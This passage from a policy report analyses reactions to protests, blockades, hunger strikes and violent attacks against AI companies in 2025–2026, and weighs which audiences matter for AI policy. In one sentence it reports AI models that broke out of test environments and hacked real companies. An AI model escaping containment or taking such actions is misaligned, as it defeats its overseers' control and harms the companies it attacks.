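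The EU's scientific advisers had not concluded that genetically modified crops were dangerous. The experts lost control because shoppers could now refuse the food, and supermarkets, which earned nothing from selling seed, had good reason to please them. Culpepper says business loses influence when it is divided in this way. Scientists still assess the risks, but politicians decide how to respond. Since 2015, EU countries have been able to ban the cultivation of a crop even after European scientists have found it safe, and more than half have done so.

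Some activists also used violent tactics and destroyed test crops. In 2000 a jury acquitted 28 Greenpeace activists of criminal damage after they attacked a field of GM maize in Norfolk. It is hard to say how much such actions contributed, because the BSE scandal, the peaceful campaigns and the supermarkets' decisions all came within a few years of one another. In the United States, which had no comparable food scandal, the same technology spread with little public attention. By 2000, GM varieties made up more than half of the country's soybean crop.

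Data centers resemble GM food more than safety evaluations do, because a community can refuse a data center without winning a technical argument. If people blamed a disaster on AI after years of assurances from companies, safety evaluations could become a public issue too. Attacks on AI companies and blockades of their offices might also draw attention to evaluations, but they could instead shift the debate to public order.

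### How far the premise holds

The ratings of public attention in the table are rough judgments, since pollsters seldom ask about individual venues.

| Venue | Who decides | Who is consulted | Voters following | Does the premise hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks | Company leaders | Staff and chosen experts | Very few | Yes, within limits that state laws set |
| Agreements with evaluators | Companies and evaluators | Other specialists | Very few | Yes |
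| EU standards and code of practice | Expert committees and the Commission | Companies, academics, advocacy groups | Very few | Yes, though not all the experts work for business |
| Digital Omnibus | EU governments and Parliament | Companies and advocacy groups | Few, except on nudification | Mostly on attention, less on expert control |
| Federal bills | Congress and the president | Companies and advocacy groups | Some | For drafting, much less for passage |
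| State laws | Legislators and governors | Companies and advocacy groups | Some, and more in big fights | For drafting, much less for passage |
| Data center ballots | Local voters | Residents and developers | Many | No |

The venues also depend on one another. If Congress passed a law requiring outside evaluations, the vote might draw public attention, but someone would still have to decide what counts as an adequate test, probably in a committee that few voters had heard of. A federal law that overrides state rules could also prevent people who had been winning in state legislatures from shaping policy there. Companies use public appeals as well as quiet methods. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) covers a public letter in which Amodei asked the federal government to adopt his proposals for all frontier AI companies. The proposals met with a chilly reception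 outside Anthropic.

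## How have these audiences reacted to radical action against AI companies?

Radical action against AI companies is recent, and researchers have hardly studied how people react to it. Most of the evidence comes from news reports, court cases, and statements by activists and companies. Pollsters have measured the general public's views of AI several times, but there are no comparable measurements for sympathizers or officials.

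Two groups appear in most of the coverage. PauseAI, which the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, wants a temporary pause in training the most powerful general AI systems. It holds small protests and forbids its members to break the law. PauseAI is moderate mainly in its tactics, since halting training would be a drastic step. Stop AI, which began in 2024, practices civil disobedience. Its two founders came from PauseAI, and Holly Elmore, who leads the separate organization PauseAI US, says she "kicked them out" for wanting to break the law (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*).

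### Blockades and hunger strikes

In February 2025, Stop AI activists blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. Police arrested three of them, including Stop AI cofounder Guido Reichstadter, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. That November, while the case was ongoing, someone working for the activists' defense walked on stage during a public interview with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and handed him a subpoena.

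In September 2025, Reichstadter and two others went on hunger strike outside AI companies' offices. Reichstadter's strike at Anthropic lasted 30 days, according to Futurism. Michael Trazzi spent a week outside Google DeepMind in London. He thought a one-day protest was too easy for a company to ignore, as he explained in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*

A hunger strike on a sidewalk doesn't obstruct anyone and is usually legal, so it isn't disruptive in the sense used here. It might still work as a signal, since people who go without food for a month clearly care about the issue. But the national politicians in the Belgian asylum experiment showed little interest in how committed the marchers were.

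Protests became more frequent in 2026. In March, nearly 200 people marched past the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. In August, 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours before they were removed (Wilkins, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*, 2026). An October rally outside OpenAI's headquarters was part of a nationwide protest for a freeze on rapid AI development (KQED, *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters*, 2026).

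On November 19, 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people demonstrated outside its headquarters, and some of them blocked the front doors. In *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, Pho (2026) describes seeing police handcuff at least four people and then form a wall in front of the entrance. Stop AI took part in the protest. One of those handcuffed was Reichstadter, whom Stop AI said in April it had removed in 2025, so it can be hard to tell whether an activist represents an organization.

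Four days later, 22-year-old Elliot Callender began a hunger strike outside the same building to demand that Anthropic stop working on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves. According to *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026), his other demands included an end to all AI training and development, and spending at least 80% of the company's cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. The strike was in its tenth day on December 2.

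### Threats and attacks

On November 21, 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after callers told police that a cofounder of Stop AI was threatening to kill people there. Stop AI said a senior member had renounced nonviolence and assaulted another member who had kept him from buying weapons. The group denounced him and said it had warned the authorities and AI companies. He disappeared and was still missing in April 2026.

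On April 10, 2026, someone tried to firebomb Sam Altman's house. About an hour later, police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. A federal complaint described by Fortune (2026) alleges that he intended to kill Altman and was carrying a document that listed other AI executives. He pleaded not guilty. Two days after the attack, someone fired a gun near Altman's house, and police arrested two people. It is unclear whether they were targeting Altman.

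The *Wall Street Journal* reported in July 2026 that violent threats against AI companies were rising. The opening of its report, which a forum user reposted in *Public AI Blow Back*, describes a man who followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby on April 15. He showed a guard an envelope with an executive's name on it and said the executive was going to be killed and he needed to warn someone. Nobody was hurt, and police made no arrest. The *Journal* had seen records of the incident, but the man may have been making a threat, giving a genuine warning, or confused.

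In September 2026, vandals in Montreal smashed windows and sprayed graffiti at Mila, Quebec's AI research institute, and damaged a nearby AI company's building. *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that police suspected about ten people. Police questioned a 25-year-old woman and released her without conditions. Nobody was reported hurt, but this report's definition of violence includes property destruction.

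None of these incidents was an official action by an activist group. The man accused of the firebombing had posted on both groups' online forums, but both groups say he was never a member, so strictly speaking he was not part of a radical flank. But members of the public or officials who don't know this may still hold PauseAI responsible.

### The general public

No published poll appears to have measured how any of these actions changed public opinion. The best model for such a study is Social Change Lab's work on the British oil depot blockades of April 2022. The group commissioned three surveys of about 2,000 people each, one before the protests, one during them and one near their end, and asked about both climate policy and the protesters.

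Polls taken before and after the attack on Altman's house don't show whether public opinion changed, because their questions differed. In a YouGov (2026) poll that ended eight days before the attack, Americans were asked how they felt about advances in AI, and 54% chose "cautious" and 47% "concerned". A month after the attack, 71% of respondents to an Economist/YouGov poll said AI was developing too fast and 51% were pessimistic about its effects on society, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

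Comparing results from different pollsters would be just as misleading. The share who thought AI was developing too fast was seven points lower in AP-NORC's October poll than in YouGov's May poll, but the two organizations recruit people and word questions differently.

Opinion of AI was also getting worse before the attack. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% of Americans in a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025. Nolan (2026), in *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise*, cites a Gallup poll in which the share of Generation Z who felt angry about AI rose from 22% to 31% in a year. If these trends had continued, a later poll would have looked worse for AI companies even without an attack.

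The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* comes closest to a proper before-and-after comparison. The center asked the same questions at least a month before the attack and again two to three months after it.

| View | February–March 2026 | June–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will affect the US negatively over the next ten years | 42% | 39% |
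| The government has done too little to regulate AI | No significant difference | 68% |
| Oppose new data centers in the area | 49% | 61% |
| Support new data centers in the area | 21% | 14% |

If the attack had turned many people against the movement's goals, we might expect support for regulation to have fallen, but it didn't. This is mildly reassuring for safety advocates, but the surveys could easily have missed a small effect. The later survey had 1,320 respondents and a margin of error of 3.5 points. If the earlier one was about as large, a change between them would need to be roughly five points to stand out from chance. If half of Americans heard about the attack, and support for more regulation fell by six points among them, the national figure would fall by only three points.

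The survey also didn't ask about activists or the attack. People could have come to dislike PauseAI and still wanted the government to regulate AI, much as people in several climate experiments disliked the protesters without changing their minds about policy.

Local campaigns explain the jump in opposition to data centers better than the attack does. People were protesting against data centers in dozens of states, and New York and Texas had paused permits for large ones. The attack is unlikely to be the cause, because if it had made people more hostile to the industry, we would expect their general views of AI to have worsened too.

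Commentators on TikTok and similar platforms downplayed or justified the violence, according to Dawn's *Resentment around AI spurs violence against tech figures* (2026), and The Week's *AI* reports that some activists called the accused a hero. These posts don't show how common such views are, because shocking posts spread further than ordinary ones and most people never post about the news.

There is even less evidence of how these audiences reacted to nonviolent action. Reporters covered the blockades and hunger strikes, but people can read about a protest without agreeing with it. Trazzi, however, considers the attention his own protest received a sign of public support.

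### Sympathizers

Organized sympathizers condemned the violence almost unanimously. PauseAI and Stop AI both did so after the 2025 threat and again after the firebombing. Duffy's *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* describes mainstream AI safety groups moving quickly to distance themselves. These statements are more reliable evidence of the groups' official positions than of their supporters' feelings, because an organization that failed to condemn an attack would risk its reputation and perhaps a police investigation.

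The movement was split over tactics before the violence began. When OpenAI locked down its offices after a threat, PauseAI US said it had not worked with Stop AI since Stop AI began. But Transformer notes that PauseAI had organized a protest in 2024 with the man accused of making the threat. Stop AI has been openly hostile to other people worried about AI. In 2025, one of its activists interrupted a conference of effective altruists, many of whom work on AI safety, and called a speaker a murderer. Another protester shouted at an event with Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who warns about the technology's dangers.

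Moderate organizations have also distanced themselves from their own staff over radical statements. The Center for AI Safety hired the podcaster John Sherman as its director of public engagement in 2025, but quickly parted with him when it emerged that he had once called burning down AI labs the proper reaction to AI's risks.

In the Austrian experiment described earlier, moderates gained from a radical flank when they distanced themselves from it. PauseAI might benefit in the same way, but only if people can tell the groups apart, and the names "PauseAI" and "Stop AI" are easy to confuse. Elmore was flying to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the firebombing happened. When she landed, she faced questions about a man she says had little to do with her group, and she felt that people were smearing the group. This looks like the start of assimilation.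 It would become a negative radical flank effect if PauseAI US lost supporters or access to Congress because of the questions, but there is no public evidence that it did.

#### Whether activism prevents or encourages violence

Activists and their critics disagree about whether groups like PauseAI and Stop AI make lone violence more likely. PauseAI argues that people with legitimate fears are more likely to act alone if they have no peaceful channels, according to The Decoder (2026). Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that nonviolent organizing gives people "something other than violence to do". The independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt replies that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalize anxious young people, even if nobody calls for violence.

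The accused man's history partly supports both views. He joined PauseAI's Discord server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. PauseAI says none explicitly called for violence, though moderators warned him about an ambiguous one. He also asked on Stop AI's forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when someone told him it would.

The rules kept open advocacy of violence off the forums, but if the charges are true, they evidently didn't give him a peaceful alternative that satisfied him. We also can't infer that the forums radicalized him, because he may already have been frightened of AI when he joined. To settle this, we would need to know how many similar people gave up thoughts of violence after joining a group, but such people rarely make the news.

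#### Recruitment and donations

There seem to be no public figures on how membership or donations changed after any of these events, whereas Haines had income records, though patchy ones, for the civil rights groups. Goldman reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, is PauseAI's largest single funder, but that doesn't show whether donors reacted to Stop AI.

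Protest turnout can't show whether the violence in April made people more or less willing to attend. The march in March 2026 drew nearly 200 people, and Trazzi called it the largest AI safety protest in American history at that point. The demonstration in November drew more than 100. The violence clearly didn't end street protest, but two crowds on different occasions are too little evidence to judge its effect on turnout.

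There are also anecdotes about recruitment. Slashdot's *WSJ Reports on 'Hard-line Activists Ramping Up for the War With AI'* summarizes a second *Wall Street Journal* report, which describes young people leaving their careers to fight AI in the San Francisco Bay Area. Some joined protest groups, and others went to think tanks and nonprofits. The report connects the movement's growth to layoffs, data centers and other harms that people attribute to AI, so blockades may not have recruited these activists.

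Many sympathizers remain reluctant to break the law. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) notes a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates consider the danger and how open they are to drastic measures. However, *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* (Katsuyama, 2026) describes AI researchers among the protesters outside Anthropic in November.

### Officials and companies

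The clearest official response has been law enforcement. Police arrested people for blocking doors, and a judge barred Reichstadter from OpenAI's premises after an earlier arrest. In December 2025 he was jailed for allegedly breaking that order. The man accused of the firebombing faces more serious charges, including attempted murder. These responses don't show that officials became more hostile to the movement, since police would probably also arrest people for blocking the doors of a bank.

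Changes in security are harder to interpret. During the 2025 lockdown, OpenAI told staff to hide their badges and avoid clothes with its logo, in direct response to the threat. After the firebombing, Mother Jones (2026) reported that chief executives were spending more on personal security, but companies had started increasing this spending earlier. Gerut (2025), in *Fear sweeps the C-suite*, attributes the earlier rise to attacks such as the murder of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive in December 2024, which had nothing to do with AI.

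The firebombing also affected how executives talked about their critics. Altman acknowledged "a time of great anxiety about AI" but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". Mother Jones took this partly as a complaint about a critical *New Yorker* investigation published that week. Fortune (2026) reported that days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, criticized both "doomers", for their dark view of humanity, and people who promise an AI paradise. If company leaders treat investigative reporting, warnings of extinction and firebombing as parts of one problem, they encourage assimilation. But Lehane already disagreed with the doomers' outlook, so his remarks don't show that the attack changed his mind.

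Extremism researchers have also been following violent anti-AI rhetoric. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research organization, found that this rhetoric often mentions the environment and electricity rates. It also describes a study by Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who argues that AI makes violence more likely partly because nobody can identify who is responsible for a harmful decision. This research covers public threats, and there is little public evidence about whether police monitor PauseAI or Stop AI.

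Elected officials have also become targets. In April 2026, someone fired 13 bullets through the front door of Indianapolis city councilmember Ron Gibson, who had supported a data center, and left a note opposing data centers. No one seems to have studied whether the attack made other councilors more afraid to approve data centers or more determined not to give in to violence. The state pauses on data center permits came later, but large peaceful campaigns and rising public opposition explain them at least as well as fear does.

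#### No known concessions

No AI company is known to have changed its policies because of a blockade, a hunger strike or an attack, and no legislator appears to have publicly credited one of these actions with changing their position. Such actions may still have influenced officials, who have good reason not to admit it.

Callender's hunger strike gives an unusually clear measure of Anthropic's responsiveness because Callender set eight conditions and promised to stop if the company met any one of them (TechSpot, *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day*, 2026). The strike was still going on December 2, so Anthropic had presumably met none by then.

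The model of concessions introduced earlier suggests why. Ending all AI development would destroy Anthropic's business, so K, the cost of the concession, would be enormous. K would be much lower for another demand. According to InternetUA's *Активіст третій день голодує біля Anthropic, вимагаючи попередити про ризики ШІ* (2026), Callender wanted the company to warn its roughly 250 million users that AI might pose an existential threat. But he planned to take the protest to OpenAI if Anthropic refused. Anthropic therefore had less to gain by conceding, since refusing would also eventually rid it of the protest. The company might also worry that a concession would attract more hunger strikers.

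Callender said several Anthropic employees had been sympathetic. This is one protester's impression of a few conversations, and people are often polite to a hunger striker. Even if the impression is accurate, it shows only that some staff approved, and they may have no say in the company's policies.

### Separating protests from AI incidents

Even with better data, it would be hard to isolate the effect of these actions because AI companies were also in the news for other reasons. In the week of the firebombing, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos that it considered too dangerous to release to the public, and the *New Yorker* published its investigation of Altman. A change in opinion between early April and May could have come from any of the three.

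In August 2026 the protests were partly a response to AI incidents. *Protesters dressed as rogue AI agents target OpenAI in Bellevue* (Bishop, 2026) describes demonstrators in hot pink "AI agent" vests entering an OpenAI lobby with balloons and singing "Happy Rogue Day to OpenAI". If incidents both frighten the public and prompt protests, concern and protest will rise together even if the protests persuade nobody. The protests might also make people remember the incidents for longer, in which case we couldn't divide their combined effect between them.

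The same problem applies to policymakers. Hashim credited AI incidents and employees' warnings, not blockades or hunger strikes, with making Anthropic's draft bill hard to defend. The warnings may have mattered more to legislators because employees have inside knowledge. But some legislators would also have seen the protests on the news, including the occupation of OpenAI's office in Washington.

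## Which audience matters most for AI policy?

People who want stricter AI rules disagree about whom to persuade first. Some would start with officials and experts, and others with the public. A third camp thinks radicals and moderates help each other, so the movement doesn't have to choose. If how much an audience matters depends on who makes the decision, each answer could be right for some AI decisions and wrong for others.

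### Officials and experts first

Anton Leicht, who has also warned about AI becoming a partisan issue, argues that a fairly small number of legislators, advisers and researchers will settle most technical AI rules, and that they listen to people they trust. In his view, advocates need years to earn that trust and could lose it quickly if officials linked them to protesters who block doors. Transformer reports that he thinks courting the public leads people to link sensible AI safety groups with "perceived crackpot protesters".

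Some people who share PauseAI's fears want it to stop looking like an activist group. One critic accepted that its members are thoughtful and don't destroy things, but argued that their slogans and marches remind people of activists who do. If the public increasingly assumes that activists care more about their cause than about the truth, even a polite march could make warnings about AI less believable.

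A PauseAI protester replied that in Britain, which has a large demonstration most weeks, people mostly like the activists they agree with. The protester also said that politicians sometimes ask lobbyists where the protests are if an issue is so important. The critic admitted that the claim about falling trust was only an impression. Experiments on protest also support the protester's side, since they found backlash against extreme tactics, while reading about peaceful protest tends to raise support for a cause. There is therefore much better evidence for avoiding people who destroy property than for avoiding marches.

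Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research organization Redwood Research, argues in *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (Shlegeris, 2025) that working with insiders also improves an advocate's thinking. He tries to persuade staff at AI companies to adopt relatively cheap safety measures. They know the subject well, so they notice when he bluffs, and they often teach him something. People campaigning for a pause mostly address audiences who know little about AI and whose attention they have to win, so a weak argument can survive for longer.

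Shlegeris uses "radicals" for people who want costly restrictions on AI, whatever their tactics. He is excited about many radical projects and says moderates' advantage in thinking isn't a strong reason to believe their strategy is right. His argument supports having some advocates specialize in talking with experts, but it doesn't give them a reason to shun radicals.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, objected that moderates also fool themselves. He pointed to work associated with Open Philanthropy, a large funder, that put the median date for human-level AI around 2050 and the risk of catastrophe at about 5%. He argued that people believed these numbers because they sounded reasonable. Others replied that someone can use moderate strategies without holding moderate beliefs. Shlegeris himself agrees that moderates can become too friendly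 with AI companies. Nobody has measured which camp reasons better, and both sides argue from examples they chose.

Transformer credits insiders with influencing President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the British institute that tests models, and parts of the EU's AI Act. But President Trump rescinded the order, and the EU has postponed some of the Act's requirements. Insiders can also lose influence when the officials they persuaded are replaced.

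### The public first

PauseAI argues that even officials who agree with it need a political reason to act. It says a member of the European Parliament told its organizers that she shared their position but needed more public support. One of its Australian volunteers met a politician's adviser who claimed that no constituent had ever mentioned AI. Most people who worry about AI never contact a politician, so PauseAI trains volunteers to write letters and hold meetings.

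Voters may also be the only group that can outweigh the industry's money. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* reported in March 2026 that political committees favoring AI had raised almost $200 million, more than double what groups favoring regulation had raised. Advocates of regulation are unlikely to match that, so they may have to rely on votes, which companies can't cast.

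PauseAI concedes that governments sometimes act on AI without public pressure, but argues that one administration can easily undo another's policy if no voters would miss it. The revocation of Biden's order fits this argument well. Culpepper's theory and the data center ballots also suggest that business is easier to beat when voters pay attention.

Advocates may struggle to control what an aroused public demands. Critics worry that more skilled politicians, or even AI companies, could take over a mass movement for their own purposes. Another Australian volunteer estimates that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. A movement that grew out of anger about electricity bills might win cheaper electricity without securing any limits on AI models.

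PauseAI answers that public concern will grow anyway, and that it is better for a group with a clear demand to organize it. It has also written a code of conduct and can stop local groups from using its name. These precautions sound sensible, but PauseAI's biggest protest drew about 300 people, so it can't yet show that they would work in a large movement.

Groups that put the public first can still oppose radical tactics. PauseAI keeps its own protests legal and refuses to ally with groups that it expects to encourage violence. It holds marches to show how many people care, and high turnout was one of the two features of protests that made Belgium's national politicians more willing to act. PauseAI and the insiders disagree mostly about what to demand and how publicly to demand it, and they would give similar advice about blockades.

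### Radicals and moderates as a pincer

A PauseAI volunteer who had worked in machine learning replied to Shlegeris that advocates could use both approaches. The volunteer compared them to a pincer movement, saying that a radical flank makes an audience more willing to listen to moderates. The volunteer hadn't joined PauseAI to create this effect, but it made the volunteer less worried about doing harm if PauseAI's position turned out to be wrong.

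Another writer in these debates made a similar argument about bargaining, saying that a government has a reason to compromise with a peaceful movement because some of its supporters may join a more destructive one if they are ignored. The writer intended to remain a moderate but didn't want the activists to disappear. The writer cited Gandhi and Martin Luther King Jr. as examples, though King is an awkward one because he openly defended sit-ins and marches that blocked streets.

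Cathy Rogers, a consultant with Social Change Lab, gave Transformer a more recent example. Insulate Britain blocked major roads, which most people disliked, but drew a great deal of attention to home insulation. More moderate groups then made progress and the government changed some of its policies, as we would expect if the pincer worked. However, energy prices also rose sharply around that time, which gave ministers another reason to care about insulation. Rogers also warns that violence can bring down a whole movement.

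Moderates in the Austrian experiment gained only when they distanced themselves from the radicals, and the French experiment showed no gain. These results don't support the idea that radicals help moderates regardless of anyone's intentions. Combining radical and moderate pressure probably works only if moderates make it obvious that they are a separate group.

The bargaining version also depends on whether a concession would calm the protesters. A testing law might satisfy someone who joined a blockade because companies weren't testing their models, but probably not someone who thinks any further AI development could kill everyone.

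### Staff at AI companies

Employees of AI companies may be the most important audience for some decisions, but dividing audiences into the public, sympathizers and elites hides them. Many of them share the protesters' fears, which makes them sympathizers, and the most senior researchers also influence what their companies do, which makes them elites.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Two colleagues publicly backed some of what he said without resigning. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more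 than 10% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Some employees feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. People who agree to talk to a journalist may be more worried than their colleagues, so these interviews are good evidence that such doubts exist but poor evidence of how common they are.

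Employees have influence because AI companies need highly specialized researchers. Fried and Mills report in *AI's rebellion phase* (2026) that any deal the companies make with the government or each other will also have to satisfy their top scientists. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes an example at OpenAI, based on internal messages.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also seemed to think OpenAI's staff mattered. In a leaked memo about military contracts, he claimed that OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms because it "cared about placating employees". Amodei was attacking a competitor and later apologized for the memo's tone, so the memo is weak evidence.

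#### Does outside protest help them?

Protesters already try to reach employees. When Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in 2025, he appealed to employees as well as management and directors, according to *Hunger strike 2 this time in front of DeepMind*. He wanted DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say the company would halt frontier development if all the other major companies agreed to do the same. An employee could support this without asking DeepMind to give up its business. A critic replied that the other companies would never agree unless a government made them, so the statement would achieve little.

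A protest at OpenAI in March 2026 was more confrontational. Demonstrators chanted "Quit your job!" and wrote it in chalk on the street. Platformer's reporter saw people who seemed to be employees walk past without making eye contact. They may have felt guilty or annoyed, or they may have been in a hurry.

Protests could strengthen worried employees by showing them that outsiders share their concerns. They could also lead journalists to ask executives questions that staff had been asking in private. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) reports that Coxon joined the demonstration outside Anthropic in November. A former insider can give a protest credibility that other demonstrators can't. But Coxon had resigned two months earlier, so Coxon's participation doesn't show that protesters changed an employee's mind.

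Protests could also embarrass these employees. Someone who objects to a release may be taken less seriously if colleagues associate the objection with protesters blocking the front door. Threats are worse, because staff who have to hide their badges may come to see critics as dangerous and management as their protection.

Asking worried employees to quit also conflicts with Shlegeris's strategy, which depends on having sympathetic people inside. If every researcher who doubted a model's safety resigned, the remaining staff would probably find the model easier to release. But a company might slow down if enough researchers threatened to leave and it couldn't replace them. A few resignations spread over a year are unlikely to have this effect.

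Employees published their statement in July, before students occupied OpenAI's Washington office and protesters blocked Anthropic's doors, which suggests they didn't need protests to make them worry. In explaining their concerns publicly, they have mostly cited the technology, including models that broke out of test environments and hacked real companies.

Peaceful protest probably helps employees slightly when its demand is close to one they have already made. Violence probably hurts them, and a blockade could help or hurt. Companies could learn more by regularly surveying staff anonymously about safety and comparing answers from before and after a protest, but they might not publish the results.

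### Lawful groups with drastic demands

These audiences' reactions are harder to predict for groups such as PauseAI, which obey the law but ask for something drastic. Most protest studies compare a march with a blockade or a riot, so they are a poor guide to how people react to lawful marches with different demands. The animal rights experiment tested demands separately from tactics and found that a radical demand made the group making it less popular.

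But a pause may not seem radical for much longer. In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later favored voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for the whole industry. Wanting the ability to slow down is still far from wanting to pause now. But PauseAI may seem less extreme to a legislator who has heard these warnings from inside the companies than to a voter who hasn't.

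People may also like the demand more than the group. One sympathetic observer noted that a statement against superintelligence organized by the Future of Life Institute won much broader support than a similar one from PauseAI. People may not want to associate with protesters, or the institute may just be better known. Researchers could separate these explanations by showing people the same statement under different organizations' names.

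### Three decisions

The table compares the probable effects of a nonviolent blockade and a violent attack on three decisions. These are rough judgments, since nobody has measured the effects directly.

| Decision | Who decides | Blockade | Attack | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's release of a model | Company leaders, under pressure from senior staff | Little direct effect | Tighter security and a harder time for internal critics | Fairly high on direct effects, low on staff |
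| A national bill | Congress and the president | More attention, with an unclear effect on votes | Probably harmful | Low |
| A local data center vote | Local voters | No effect or a small loss | Probably a larger loss | Moderate |

#### A release decision

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Some weeks later, it said it would release the model broadly but initially limit its most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). OpenAI's stated reasons came from its own assessment of the model, which protesters could not have influenced.

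A blockade lasting a few hours costs a company little, while delaying its best model could drive away customers and investors. Competition makes delay even less attractive, because no company wants to slow down alone. We can therefore be fairly confident that a small blockade won't change a release date by itself. A long campaign that persuaded many customers to leave would be a more serious threat.

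Protesters could also win this decision without getting what they want. Anthropic said in August that it had no plans to release a model it called Model 2, but its staff were already using it heavily, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A company spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Activists who fear that AI will help build its own successors may care more about how companies use their models internally than about when customers get them.

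#### A national bill

A bill that specialists have helped to draft still needs votes in Congress and usually the president's support. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause", because China wouldn't. A blockade in San Francisco gives someone who holds this view little reason to change it. An international agreement that also bound China would answer the objection more directly.

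Individual legislators may be easier to influence. A few dozen calls can sometimes change a legislator's vote, so a blockade that prompted sympathizers to call might help a bill even if it annoyed most voters. It would hurt the bill if angry opponents made more calls. Moderates might also gain if their bill looked like the safer alternative.

An attack would let the bill's opponents talk about public order instead of AI. Evidence from House votes in the 1960s suggests that violence was more likely to hurt a movement than to help it. But that evidence comes from a very different conflict, and no one has studied how disruptive protest affects votes on a technical bill. Timing adds to the uncertainty, because the same blockade might have no effect in a year without a bill but a large effect in the week of a close vote.

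#### A local data center vote

Voters decide referendums, so the research on the general public is most useful there. Opponents of data centers won nearly every vote in November 2026, so radical action has little room to improve their results.

How much radical protest could hurt a ballot campaign depends mostly on how close the vote is. If 60% of voters support a ban and a blockade turns 2% of all voters against it, the ban still passes with 58%. If only 51% support it, the same loss leaves it with 49% and it fails. Even a two-point loss is uncertain, because in several experiments people disliked disruptive protesters without changing their minds about the policy. An attack on a local official would be riskier, since the campaign might spend its last days answering questions about the attacker.

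When the council makes the decision instead, the threat mechanism is more plausible than in Congress, because councilors have to deal with local disruption. But the squat in the Belgian experiment made local politicians more inclined to call the police and less willing to meet the protesters. Where residents can force a referendum, as they did in Clarksville, collecting signatures is probably a safer strategy than blocking city hall.
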